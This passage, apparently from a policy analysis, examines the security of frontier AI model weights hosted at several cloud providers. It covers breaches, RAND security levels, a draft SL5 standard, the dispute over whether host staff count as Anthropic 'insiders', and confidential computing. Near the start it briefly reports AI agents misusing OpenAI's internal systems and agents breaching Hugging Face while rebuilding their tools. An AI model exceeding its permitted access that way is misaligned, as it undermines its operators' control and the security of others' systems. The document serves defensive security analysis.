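| Fireworks, second intrusion | Same day | Fireworks | Yang |
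| Flaws at neoclouds, 2026 | Some known publicly for over three years | Outside testers | Nanos and colleagues |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Four days | Hugging Face | Nanos and colleagues |
| Agents' misuse of OpenAI's internal systems, 2026 | More than seven weeks | OpenAI | Nanos and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Up to three weeks before press reports | A source who told Bloomberg | Fortune; SiliconANGLE |

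The intruders in the two breaches discovered most quickly were easy to notice. The agents at Hugging Face kept rebuilding their tools, and the criminals at Fireworks ran an unauthorized job. A state group that wanted to copy weights would probably be more careful. If a limit on outgoing data stretched the copying over nine days, as in the earlier example, a host that noticed within four days could stop the transfer, but if it took a month to notice, the copying would already be finished.

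The State Department caught the Microsoft intrusion because its staff had written their own alert. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive license, so customers without that license could not have caught the intrusion this way. A developer that uses many cloud providers likewise needs detailed logs from each of them, and has to monitor them all.

Even after a breach is discovered, the public may not get a correct explanation. In September 2023, Microsoft wrote that the key had probably leaked through a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realized it had no evidence of this, but it corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. According to the Atlantic Council, the board ceased to exist in early 2025 because of government cuts and disruption. Most of what is public about the 2026 breaches comes from the companies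 involved.

### What counts of reported flaws measure

In March 2026, according to the Atlantic Council, the US National Vulnerability Database contained 339,010 flaws, and a government catalog of flaws that attackers had exploited contained 1,551. Submissions of new flaws rose 32 percent in 2024, and the database's staff could not keep up. Google paid outside researchers about $3.57 million in a year for reporting flaws in its cloud.

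The catalog is less than half a percent of the size of the database, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit could be higher. The ratio is also a poor guide to clouds, because both lists cover software of all kinds. A flaw can enter the catalog only if it has a public identifier, and cloud providers often don't issue one when they can fix the problem without any action by customers. Microsoft and Google said in 2024 that they would issue identifiers for critical flaws, but they decide which flaws are critical. Many of the flaws that matter most for hosted weights may therefore be missing.

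The growth in submissions, like Google's payments, could reflect more flaws or more people looking for them. A provider with no reward program pays nothing, however many flaws it has. Companies can also keep quiet about breaches, and the Atlantic Council cites Oracle's communications about a 2025 incident as an example. None of these figures gives the chance of a breach at a particular provider.

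### Hyperscalers and neoclouds compared

Neoclouds seem to be worse at basic security than hyperscalers. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays outsiders to report flaws, while Microsoft and Google offer top rewards of six figures. In one comparison of four software checks, Microsoft's cloud passed them all and a low-rated provider failed them all. But another environment in Microsoft's cloud had an outdated Nvidia driver, so a good result in one part of a company doesn't guarantee the same elsewhere. Their article gives examples of failures rather than a failure rate, and it doesn't report equally thorough tests of the hyperscalers.

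The record of breaches is harder to interpret. Hyperscalers have larger security teams, but they also attract stronger attackers. Researchers had spent more than 20 years following the group that broke into Microsoft, while Fireworks was dealing with criminals who wanted money. Differences in detection can also skew the comparison. For illustration, if hyperscalers detected 80 percent of their breaches and neoclouds detected 20 percent, four known breaches at each would imply true totals of five for hyperscalers and 20 for neoclouds.

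More cases are appearing, though with few public details. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier et al., 2026) lists a breach at Lightning AI among November's incidents and argues that neoclouds and inference providers are becoming targets. Rackspace, an older hosting company, closed its Spot cloud platform after a breach the same month (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach*).

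A typical neocloud is probably easier for criminals to break into than a hyperscaler, at least where customers share machines. There is much less evidence on whether the same is true for the most capable states, and the best-documented state intrusion was at a hyperscaler. The SemiAnalysis tests used clusters that providers had made available for review. A dedicated cluster that a neocloud builds for a frontier developer could be considerably more secure, or have problems that a tester with a customer's access would never see.

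## What weight-security standards require when several companies host a model

Differences between hosts would matter less if every host had to meet one recognized standard for protecting weights. No such standard existed in mid-2026, but developers and governments shared a rough scale, and drafts of stricter rules had begun to appear.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND built the scale in 2024 from interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior people at frontier AI companies. RAND sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, then estimated the minimum security measures a developer would need to stop each group. Each level of the scale includes the measures of all the levels below it.

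| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Access controls and logs; an ordinary cloud data center |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who put in moderate effort | Weights only on servers; a key management system; guarded buildings |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Narrow software interfaces to the weights; an insider threat program; sweeps for hidden devices |
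| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, which can run over 100 a year | Isolated weight storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; tight limits on hardware suppliers |

RAND describes these lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so two hosts that both claim SL3 may have taken different security measures. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed widely about the highest ones. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

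RAND wrote the levels for developers, but under one SL3 measure, a developer's supply chain should be as secure as the developer itself. That supply chain surely includes any company that hosts the weights, so a developer can't reach SL3 by securing only its own offices and code.

### Drafts of stricter standards

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its members include data center operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In March 2026, the group published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. In it, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) cover only the measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1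 billion.

Under the draft, developers keep the weights in a "weight enclave," a small group of machines that run only approved and signed code. A larger research network with no internet connection surrounds the enclave. Hardware at the enclave's edge limits how fast data can leave, so that a thief who defeats every other defense still can't get the weights out in a useful time. Each enclave must fit inside one facility. A developer may have enclaves at several facilities but may not link them directly, and staff must carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives.

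The US government's work is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and took comments until late September. The draft describes a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in which users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and data center operators have to guard against harmful code from customers. It covers only the computing environment, leaving the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. Developers have the least control over those things when they rent.

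Guo and Tomlinson found no established standards specific to AI data center security. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* agrees and recommends building a standard in phases, starting from current good practice. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends adding AI-specific requirements to a proven set of controls, as the SL5 draft does. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications ended up in procurement rules and contracts. Wiley also notes that NIST's draft puts more emphasis on operators' obligations than on those of their customers.

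### What the host has to do

On a bare-metal cluster, a developer can encrypt stored weights, keep the keys, restrict which programs can use the weights and require two employees to approve access, all without the provider's consent. It needs that consent for anything involving the building, the provider's staff or the hardware.

| Requirement | What RAND and the SL5 draft ask for | What the developer can do alone | What needs the provider's consent |
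|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Guards and visitor logs at SL2; supervised access for everyone at SL5 | Almost nothing, unless it runs the site | Guards, escorts, searches, entry records |
| Staff vetting | Insider threat program at SL3; occasional integrity tests at SL4 | Vet its own employees | Vet the provider's technicians and administrators |
| Hardware supply chain | Careful sourcing at SL3; tight limits on suppliers at SL5 | Choose its hosts; test chips that it owns | Trace and inspect the provider's servers |
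| Network isolation | Isolated weight storage at SL4; a completely isolated network at SL5 | Firewalls and encryption in its own software | Separate cables and switches; control of the management channel |
| Limits on outgoing data | Hardware limits at SL4 | A software limit | A physical limit at the edge of the cluster |
| Logging | Records of all sensitive interactions at SL2; hardware-protected logs at SL4 | Records of its own users and programs | Records of what the provider's staff did |

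Isolating the software isn't enough, because the provider usually keeps the management channel even on a bare-metal cluster. This channel runs through a small separate processor in each server, and Guo and Tomlinson list known flaws in these processors, including some that give an attacker full remote access. A developer running flawless software on a rented server therefore still depends on whoever controls that processor.

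Staffing gets expensive when a developer uses many sites. The SL5 draft requires two people with the highest of five grades of private clearance to be present in protected areas, and one of them has to escort any vendor. A site that needs this cover around the clock has to fill 336 hours a week, or more than eight full-time jobs before holidays and sick leave. A dozen such sites would need over a hundred cleared people. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private vetting is good enough against the most capable states without government help.

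Limits on outgoing data also work less well with several hosts. In the earlier example, a limit of 10 megabits per second made the theft of a one-terabyte model take nine days, but a thief with access to three sites could copy a different third of the file from each and finish in about three. The thief would need a stolen credential or a flaw that works at all three sites, but the limit is meant to slow thieves who have that kind of access. A developer should therefore set its limits for all hosts together and compare the traffic from different sites.

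The shortage of GPUs makes hardware requirements harder to meet. SecurityWeek, reporting on an analysis by Lava Labs, wrote that the shortage often pushes new AI data centers toward less suitable processors with weaker isolation.

### What the developers have promised

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 commits the company to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, the third grade on its own scale of safeguards. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. It says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

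This is weaker than Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains the company's reasoning, which is that Anthropic would fall behind if it paused while others went ahead, and that this would be bad for safety. The current policy gives Anthropic less reason to turn down a host that can't reach SL4.

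The policy's main sections contain no separate rule for weights on another company's machines. The closest provision requires the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, to check that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with it. Anthropic (2026) also lists regular audits of its cloud environments among plans from October 2024 that are still on its policy page. According to the same page, in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 has to stop, which led to a dispute over whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders.

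Google DeepMind used RAND's scale more directly. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended SL2 for models that give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that fully automate it. It also warned that one developer's security does much less good if others don't match it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires stronger security controls once a model reaches a "High" capability rating. Those controls include access management and independent audits, but OpenAI doesn't grade them on RAND's scale. These policies don't show which level a particular host meets.

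### One model at three hosts

Suppose a developer meets SL4 in its own offices and systems, and places the same model with three companies. Host A meets SL4, host B meets SL3 and host C meets SL2. (The example is illustrative.)

| Attacker | Host A (SL4) | Host B (SL3) | Host C (SL2) | Is the model protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Stops them | Stops them | Stops them | Yes |
| Opportunistic professionals | Stops them | Stops them | Stops them | Yes |
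| Criminal syndicates | Stops them | Stops them | May not | No |
| Standard state operations | Stops them | May not | May not | No |
| Top-priority state operations | May not | May not | May not | No |

A syndicate that fails at host A can try host C, where it will find the same file. The model as a whole is therefore at SL2. If L stands for a security level, the rule is

L(model) = min(L(developer), L(host 1), …, L(host n))

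The formula should also include the developer's own security level. If the developer were only at SL2, moving the model out of host C would not raise the model's security level, although it would still remove one route to the weights.

A model is at most as secure as its least secure host. A security level means only that a system will *likely* stop the attackers in question, and the remaining risks add up across hosts. A model on three SL3 hosts is still at SL3, but it is somewhat less secure than a model on a single SL3 host.

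The rule does not apply to a host that holds only an encrypted backup and not the key, or to one that does other work for the developer and has no credentials that could be used to reach the weights.

Using several suppliers can also raise security when an attacker has to defeat all of them. The SL5 draft applies this to links between buildings by requiring two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers. If each device has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.01 percent. The draft also recommends a diverse set of suppliers for critical components, to avoid single points of failure. Neither provision conflicts with the weakest-host rule, because an attacker has to defeat both encryption devices but can steal the weights by breaching only one host.

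### Ways to raise the lowest level

The most direct remedy is to remove the strongest model from the host with the weakest security. Suppose A provides 20 percent of the developer's capacity, B 50 percent and C 30 percent. Removing the model from C raises the model's security to SL3 and leaves 70 percent of the capacity to run it. Removing it from B as well raises its security to SL4, but leaves only 20 percent. The other machines can still run weaker models, and the SL5 draft likewise allows lower-risk models outside the enclaves. Losing capacity for the best model is a serious drawback when customers mostly want that model, which is probably why developers don't do this more.

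If C has ten copies, deleting nine leaves fewer machines to attack and fewer copies to track, but the model stays at SL2 until the last usable copy is gone. The developer could still sell through C by having it forward customers' requests to B, though this would add delay and use network capacity. The developer would also need a complete list of where the weights are. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights of unreleased models.

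A developer can use contracts to require some of the measures in the host's column. The SL5 draft applies NIST controls under which a purchase contract specifies the security functions, the evidence that they work, who is responsible for what, and the tests a product must pass before the buyer accepts it. The draft also calls for prime contractors to pass security terms to their subcontractors, with checks that extend to fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. A contract that bound only Fireworks AI, for example, would not have covered the outside cloud company involved in its second breach.

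A developer renting from many hosts should probably also ask for prompt notice of a suspected breach, access to the provider's own logs, and proof that the provider has deleted the weights when the work ends. It should also ask for the right to stop paying if the host falls below the agreed security level. Otherwise it may owe years of minimum payments for machines that it no longer trusts with its best model. Developers have the most bargaining power before they sign, although they may not have much even then if capacity is short. A contract gives the host a reason to do the security work and the developer a remedy if the host doesn't, but it can't prevent theft.

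To verify security, the SL5 draft recommends continuously assessing all suppliers against the same criteria and testing a sample of chips before the developer accepts a delivery. RAND's checks also get more demanding at higher levels, from outside reviews at SL2, to attacks by an elite hired team at SL3, to repeated attempts to steal the weights at SL4.

The checks have to reach each site because one company can run both good and bad environments, as the SemiAnalysis tests of Microsoft's cloud showed. If a provider has twenty sites, two of them weak, an auditor who picks five at random will miss both weak sites 55 percent of the time. Guo and Tomlinson add that a traditional audit captures only one moment, while AI systems change constantly, so they favor automatic real-time logging. It also matters who does the checking. The SL5 draft lets a company's own security chief certify its facilities,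 and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether that gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

### Can a developer rent from many companies at SL4 or SL5?

SL4 doesn't rule out serving the public over the internet, so a developer could in principle have several hosts that all meet it. The hardware limit on outgoing data is the measure most likely to interfere with this. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful and wouldn't much affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Rough arithmetic supports the first group, at least for text. A token, which is a word or a piece of one, is about four bytes, so 10 megabits per second would carry about 300,000 tokens per second. Images, video and research work need far more bandwidth.

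Controlling who can access the weights may be a harder problem than bandwidth. Some of the experts insisted that nobody can secure weights unless the number of people authorized to access them falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic. A developer with a dozen hosts and five authorized people at each would have sixty before counting its own staff. Narrow interfaces and confidential computing could remove access for most of them by letting a host's staff run the machines without being able to read the weights. SL4 across several companies therefore depends heavily on hardware working as advertised at every one of them. In May 2025, Thiergart thought that only a few very advanced developers might be starting on SL4.

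RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart argued that it would require a radical reduction in complexity, and listed as an open question whether developers could run inference at SL5 at all. Using a dozen hosts with different chips, contracts and control software makes a system much more complex. The SL5 draft also bans outside network connections, so a developer could not follow it while serving a model to the public through three hyperscalers. The draft is mainly intended for a model that a developer keeps for its own automated research.

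RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that relies on strict partitions and one-way data links, and concludes that companies could build it now with proven technology. The design has limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach the top level. Thiergart expects any solution to involve hyperscalers, developers and the government, which suggests that rented data centers are not in themselves the obstacle.

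The SL5 draft doesn't address renting directly, and it sets no limit on the number of sites. Its listed contributors include the security chief of Fluidstack, one of Anthropic's data center partners, though this doesn't imply that he endorses all of it. A developer could plausibly lease two or three purpose-built facilities from different companies and bring them all up to SL5 for one internal model, but it couldn't plausibly do so across every cloud that sells its products. A developer with many suppliers would have to keep its most dangerous model within a small, closed group of sites and accept a lower security level everywhere else.

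It would also have to choose those sites early. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies can't add the necessary construction and chip features at short notice. They recommend building radio shielding into the structure from the start and negotiating with chipmakers before a chip's design is final. A developer that signs a ten-year lease on an ordinary data center in 2026 may therefore be unable to use it for an SL5 model in 2029, even if the owner is willing to help.

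## Whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders

Developers usually promise less protection against insiders than against outsiders, because it is hard to guard against people who need access to do their jobs. A compute provider's staff are hard to place in either group because they don't work for the developer, but some of them can reach the machines that hold its weights. This ambiguity led to a public argument in November 2025 over whether Anthropic was keeping its security commitments.

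### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, started the argument there with *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Habryka wrote the postscript on the day Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia, November 18, 2025. The rules in force were Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which had taken effect on May 14. The argument goes like this:

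1. Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams that try to steal its weights.
2. The weights are in many ordinary data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. A senior executive at any of these companies could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.
5. So Anthropic is probably breaking its own policy.

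The first premise comes almost directly from the policy. Anthropic said it would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights," and listed corporate espionage teams among those attackers, along with criminals, terrorists and its own employees. It excluded state programs that specifically target the company, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from unknown flaws. Habryka doubted that the cloud companies belong among those ten, because they wouldn't need an unknown flaw to get into their own servers, and because counting them would mean counting too many other organizations for the list to stay near ten.

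Habryka inferred the second premise from the cloud regions that offer Claude, which is reasonable but uncertain evidence, as discussed earlier. On the third premise, Habryka thought Anthropic was unlikely to have cameras or tamper-proof entry records at these sites. Even with them, Anthropic would struggle to confirm that a host had told the truth about where the servers and cameras were.

People disagreed most about the fourth premise. Habryka cited a white paper in which Anthropic described the measures a data center would need to protect data from someone with physical access, most of which were not standard practice. A commenter replied that Amazon's Nitro system gives Amazon's staff no way to log in to a customer's server, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed this claim and found no gaps. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record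 of success. The commenter's point is a good argument that a rogue employee couldn't reach a customer's data, but a weaker argument that Amazon as a company couldn't, because Amazon designs the Nitro hardware and controls its updates.

Habryka's complaint was that a written commitment should mean what it appears to mean. Habryka didn't call Anthropic's choice reckless, and wasn't sure that better security at Anthropic would be good for the world, because developers have less reason to race to build a model if rivals can steal it.

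### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, was the executive mentioned earlier who replied that ASL-3 protections apply in every environment. He said the company had made no exceptions for clouds, and agreed that an exception would have been a violation. Habryka asked whether this meant no host could extract the weights, even with an executive's help. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 policy update dealt with the concern.

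Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, gave the same answer in public. The update had excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 has to stop, defining them as insiders who have persistent access to "systems that process model weights," or who can request temporary access. Before the update, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision to a footnote.

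These two replies are compatible, because Anthropic can apply the same controls at every site without claiming that they would stop the site's owner. But a reader who saw only Clinton's first reply could easily have thought he was also claiming that the controls would stop the owner.

Karnofsky also explained why it makes sense to group a host's staff with the developer's. People with authorized access are hard to defend against wherever they work, and their company has its own reasons to vet them and keep their number small. He cited the definition used by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which depends on authorized access, not on who employs someone. He added that his main concern about models at that level of capability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups. A cloud executive who steals weights to help a competing business adds little to that risk.

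Habryka thought this stretched the word "insider" too far. None of the 5 to 15 people Habryka had asked, many with a background in security, read it that way. Habryka estimated that the wide reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100 to be excluded.

The number of excluded people matters because Anthropic had justified the exclusion partly by saying that only a "relatively small number of employees" might be able to steal a model. Suppose, for illustration, that each excluded person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. Then 75 people would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of theft, while 2,500 would add about 2.5 percentage points.

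Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights, and thought most people who met the definition would be Anthropic's own staff. He and Habryka turned out to be counting different groups. Karnofsky had in mind people with authorized access to the *weights*, but the policy's wording is access to *systems that process* the weights. He said he wasn't sure why it was worded that way.

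This largely undid his first reply. If only people with authority over the weights are sophisticated insiders, then ASL-3 is supposed to protect against most of a host's staff. Karnofsky accepted this for partners' employees who have physical access to the machines but no authority to access the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic is highly protected against them too, but said that this wasn't his call and that he didn't know all the details. Habryka still thought such protection was unlikely. Their remaining disagreement was factual, and Anthropic had published little that would let an outsider check who was right.

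### Three definitions and four hard cases

The exchange produced three possible definitions of an insider. The first covers only people who work for Anthropic. The second covers anyone, at any company, who can get access to systems that process the weights. The third covers anyone Anthropic has authorized to access the weights themselves. In the table, "in scope" means that ASL-3 is supposed to stop the person.

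| Person | Works for Anthropic | Can access the systems | Has authority over the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A host's technician who can touch the servers but not log in | In scope | Probably out of scope | In scope |
| A host's administrator who runs the servers but may not read the weights | In scope | Out of scope | In scope |
| A host's executive who orders a team to copy the weights | In scope | Probably out of scope | In scope, unless authorized |
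| A subcontractor who maintains servers at a site Anthropic leases | Depends on who hired them | Out of scope | In scope |

The technician is a borderline case under the second definition because the policy doesn't say whether "access" includes standing next to a machine. Habryka assumed it does.

A person's authority is a poor measure of the danger they pose, because the administrator who controls a server's software may be able to read the weights without permission. The second definition excludes this person from Anthropic's promise because they are well placed to steal the weights. A commenter made a related point about outside criminals, who typically break in by taking over an insider's account. If ASL-3 doesn't have to stop a well-placed insider, it is hard to see how it would stop criminals who have stolen that insider's login.

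Companies control insiders by vetting them, asking colleagues to report suspicious behavior and requiring a second person to approve access. These controls work against an employee who betrays the company, but they are much weaker when an executive gives the order on the company's behalf, since the second person works for the same boss. Theft by an executive's team is therefore closer to corporate espionage, which Anthropic put in scope, even if each member would count as an insider. Habryka argued that if such theft were out of scope, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the head of a competing company without breaching its policy. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic would still treat theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident.

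The subcontractor's status under the first definition depends on which company hired them. Habryka would have accepted Anthropic's own contractors as insiders. But a maintenance worker at an Anthropic Direct site might be employed by Anthropic's contractor, the building's owner or the operator's supplier, and do the same job with the same keys in each case.

The text of version 2.2 best supports the first definition. Anthropic attached the footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees," and its explanation of the update mentions only employees. It also addressed partners separately, requiring itself to document how models would meet the standard in "a third-party partner's environment." General usage is less clear. A commenter who searched RAND's report on securing weights found "insider threats (e.g., company employees)," which could include other people, but almost every other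 passage mentioned only employees.

Even so, Habryka's conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. Strong protection against most attackers isn't a guarantee against all of them, and Anthropic reserved the right to have its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer settle unintended ambiguities. I think Habryka was probably right about what the policy said, but nobody outside Anthropic and its hosts could tell whether the protections were good enough to comply with it.

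The choice of definition matters more as a developer adds cloud providers, because each one brings more staff. The developer has promised to stop these people under the first definition but not under the second, so under the second its promise gets weaker with each new provider, although the wording stays the same.

### When the host is also a competitor

Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all develop AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Habryka also guessed there was a 50 percent chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft had an espionage team capable of stealing the weights.

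The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that such a theft would almost certainly be a felony, that executives would go to prison, and that Microsoft would lose far more than it could gain. US law allows up to ten years in prison for stealing trade secrets, and fines on companies of up to three times the value of what they stole. Habryka answered that executives under pressure sometimes commit felonies, citing Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

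Habryka also described a near future in which theft might pay. Suppose that 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, that stealing the weights makes this 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of getting caught is 10 percent. The expected gain is 3 percent of the company's value, so the theft pays only if getting caught would cost less than 30 percent of that value. Volkswagen's shares fell by about a third in two days when its scandal broke in September 2015. A similar fall would make the theft a slight loss, even before counting prison sentences or cloud customers who leave. If the chance of getting caught were 50 percent, the threshold would drop from 30 percent to 6 percent.

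Most of the disagreement is about detection. A cloud provider could hide the copying of a model's weights fairly well, since it keeps many of the records. It would have more trouble hiding their use, because engineers would have to study the stolen model or train their own on its answers, and any of them could later talk or move to another company. A competitor also couldn't openly sell the model.

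SpaceX became a host after this exchange, and in some ways it fits Habryka's scenario better. A copy of Claude set up for SpaceX's Nvidia chips might need little work to run on the chips SpaceX keeps for itself in the same complex. But SpaceX also has a lot to lose, because Anthropic could end agreements that may bring it about $37 billion a year. Google would damage its own investment in Anthropic in that scenario.

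The motive for theft is probably growing. Karnofsky doubted that executives would support stealing weights "until/unless AI capabilities are far beyond today's," and models have improved a lot since November 2025. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as it blocks other ways of extracting a model's abilities, such as training a competing model on Claude's answers. I still think a deliberate theft by one of these hosts is unlikely in any given year, mainly because so many people would have to keep the secret.

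### Later versions of the policy

Anthropic said in version 2.2 that it would aim to clarify any unintended ambiguity in the next update, and Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification. The next update, a complete rewrite in February 2026, didn't define insiders.

Anthropic's risk report from the same month again excluded sophisticated insiders and claimed protection against corporate espionage. It kept the phrase "systems that process model weights," which Karnofsky had been unable to explain. It no longer attached the definition to "internal employees," which makes the wide reading a little easier to defend. The August 2026 risk report kept the same exclusion, according to ai.rud.is.

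Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, doesn't settle the question either. It uses "insiders" for both humans and AI systems in one place, and in another it recommends strict limits on "employees and contractors," including the chief executive. It doesn't say whether a cloud provider's technicians count as contractors.

The same version does address competitors. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers protect weights against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies bound by one wouldn't have to treat each other as threats. By that reasoning, a developer should treat a cloud provider that competes with it as a possible thief until such a regime exists.

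To fix the wording, Habryka had suggested, in order of preference, an explicit exception for major compute providers, a different word for the people Anthropic meant to exclude, or at least a clear definition of "insider." With an explicit exception, customers and governments would know that Claude's protection from its own hosts comes mostly from the law, the contracts and the hosts' self-interest, though the weights would be no safer.

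## Protecting weights in use on different makes of chip

With confidential computing, a machine decrypts the weights only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that even its operating system can't read. Chipmakers offered very different amounts of this protection in late 2026, which matters to a developer that runs the same model on several makes of chip.

### How a host unlocks the weights

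The most detailed public design is Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), which Anthropic wrote with a security company. It covers inference only and works roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the finished weights, sends the file to the host and leaves the key with a separate key service.
2. The host starts a small program inside a TEE. The program contains no secrets, and its only job is to load a model and run it.
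3. The hardware computes digital fingerprints of the software it has started and signs them with a built-in key. This signed proof is the attestation. It also contains a temporary public key that belongs to the program.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones the developer has approved.
5. If they match, the service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the program in the TEE can open it.
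6. The program decrypts the weights and starts answering requests. It should let nothing out except the answers.

The CPU and the accelerator are separate devices, so protection has to cover both. Some accelerators have their own TEE and receive the weights encrypted. With others, the system treats the accelerator as an extension of the CPU's TEE, and the weights travel unencrypted between the two. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the second approach "not airtight."

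Companies already sell services of this kind. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes how the AI developer runs models in TEEs on both the CPU and the GPU and uses Intel's attestation service to check the proofs. According to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), Google Cloud has offered customers the same Intel service since June 2026, so that they don't have to rely on Google to check its own machines.

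### Who the developer still has to trust

The developer has to trust the chipmaker, because anyone who stole the maker's signing keys could forge attestations, and a flaw in the chip could let an attacker read the protected memory. The developer also has to trust whoever writes and compiles the program inside the TEE, since one bad line of code could leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer and the host both inspect the source code, build the program separately and check that the two builds are identical.

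Where the key service runs matters just as much. The host's own key service is the most convenient, but the host could then bypass the rules and decrypt the weights, as could a thief who took over the developer's administrator account there. A developer can instead run a key service on its own machines, but must then build it securely and check every attestation correctly. The third option is to create the key inside the TEE and never let it out. RAND's SL4 effectively requires this, but it is hard to do on some current systems.

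The second option probably suits a developer with many hosts. It lowers each host's risk (p in the earlier formula) but makes the shared risk (q) depend on the key service. A thief could also copy the encrypted file from any host and keep it in case the key leaks years later.

None of this protects copies outside the TEE, such as old checkpoints, and most training still happens without this protection.

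### What each maker offered

Nvidia had gone furthest in protecting weights in use. In July 2023, its H100 became the first GPU to support confidential computing, according to Jang in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Hopper chips such as the H100 encrypt traffic between CPU and GPU but not among the eight GPUs in a server. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both, again for up to eight GPUs. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, too little for the one-terabyte model in the earlier example.

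Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, removes the eight-GPU limit. Nvidia says that it extends confidential computing across a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and StorageReview (2026) reports that it encrypts every connection in the rack. An Nvidia talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) listed checking so many parts among the challenges. If each of the 108 processors had a 0.1 percent chance of failing its check at startup (an illustrative figure), about one rack in ten would have at least one processor fail its check.

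AMD relies more on its CPUs. Jang wrote in early 2026 that AMD's GPUs have no TEE of their own, so they depend on the CPU's protection and on an encrypted link to it. AMD markets its MI350P GPU together with its EPYC CPUs for confidential computing, and its brochure for the MI350 series lists attestation of each GPU's identity. For the newer MI400 series, AMD (2026) also announced encrypted links between GPUs. This is a weaker claim than Nvidia's, since encrypting the links doesn't by itself put a whole rack inside one TEE.

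In October 2025, a Google representative told Jang that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. A month later, Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) described a "hardened TPU platform" that administrators cannot log in to and that has security comparable to a typical TEE. Google built it to protect users' data in its own services. Vahdat's *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (November 9, 2026) announced a TPU for outside customers who need similar protection. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the 8tx as suited to confidential inference and small-scale training, but still lists it as "coming soon."

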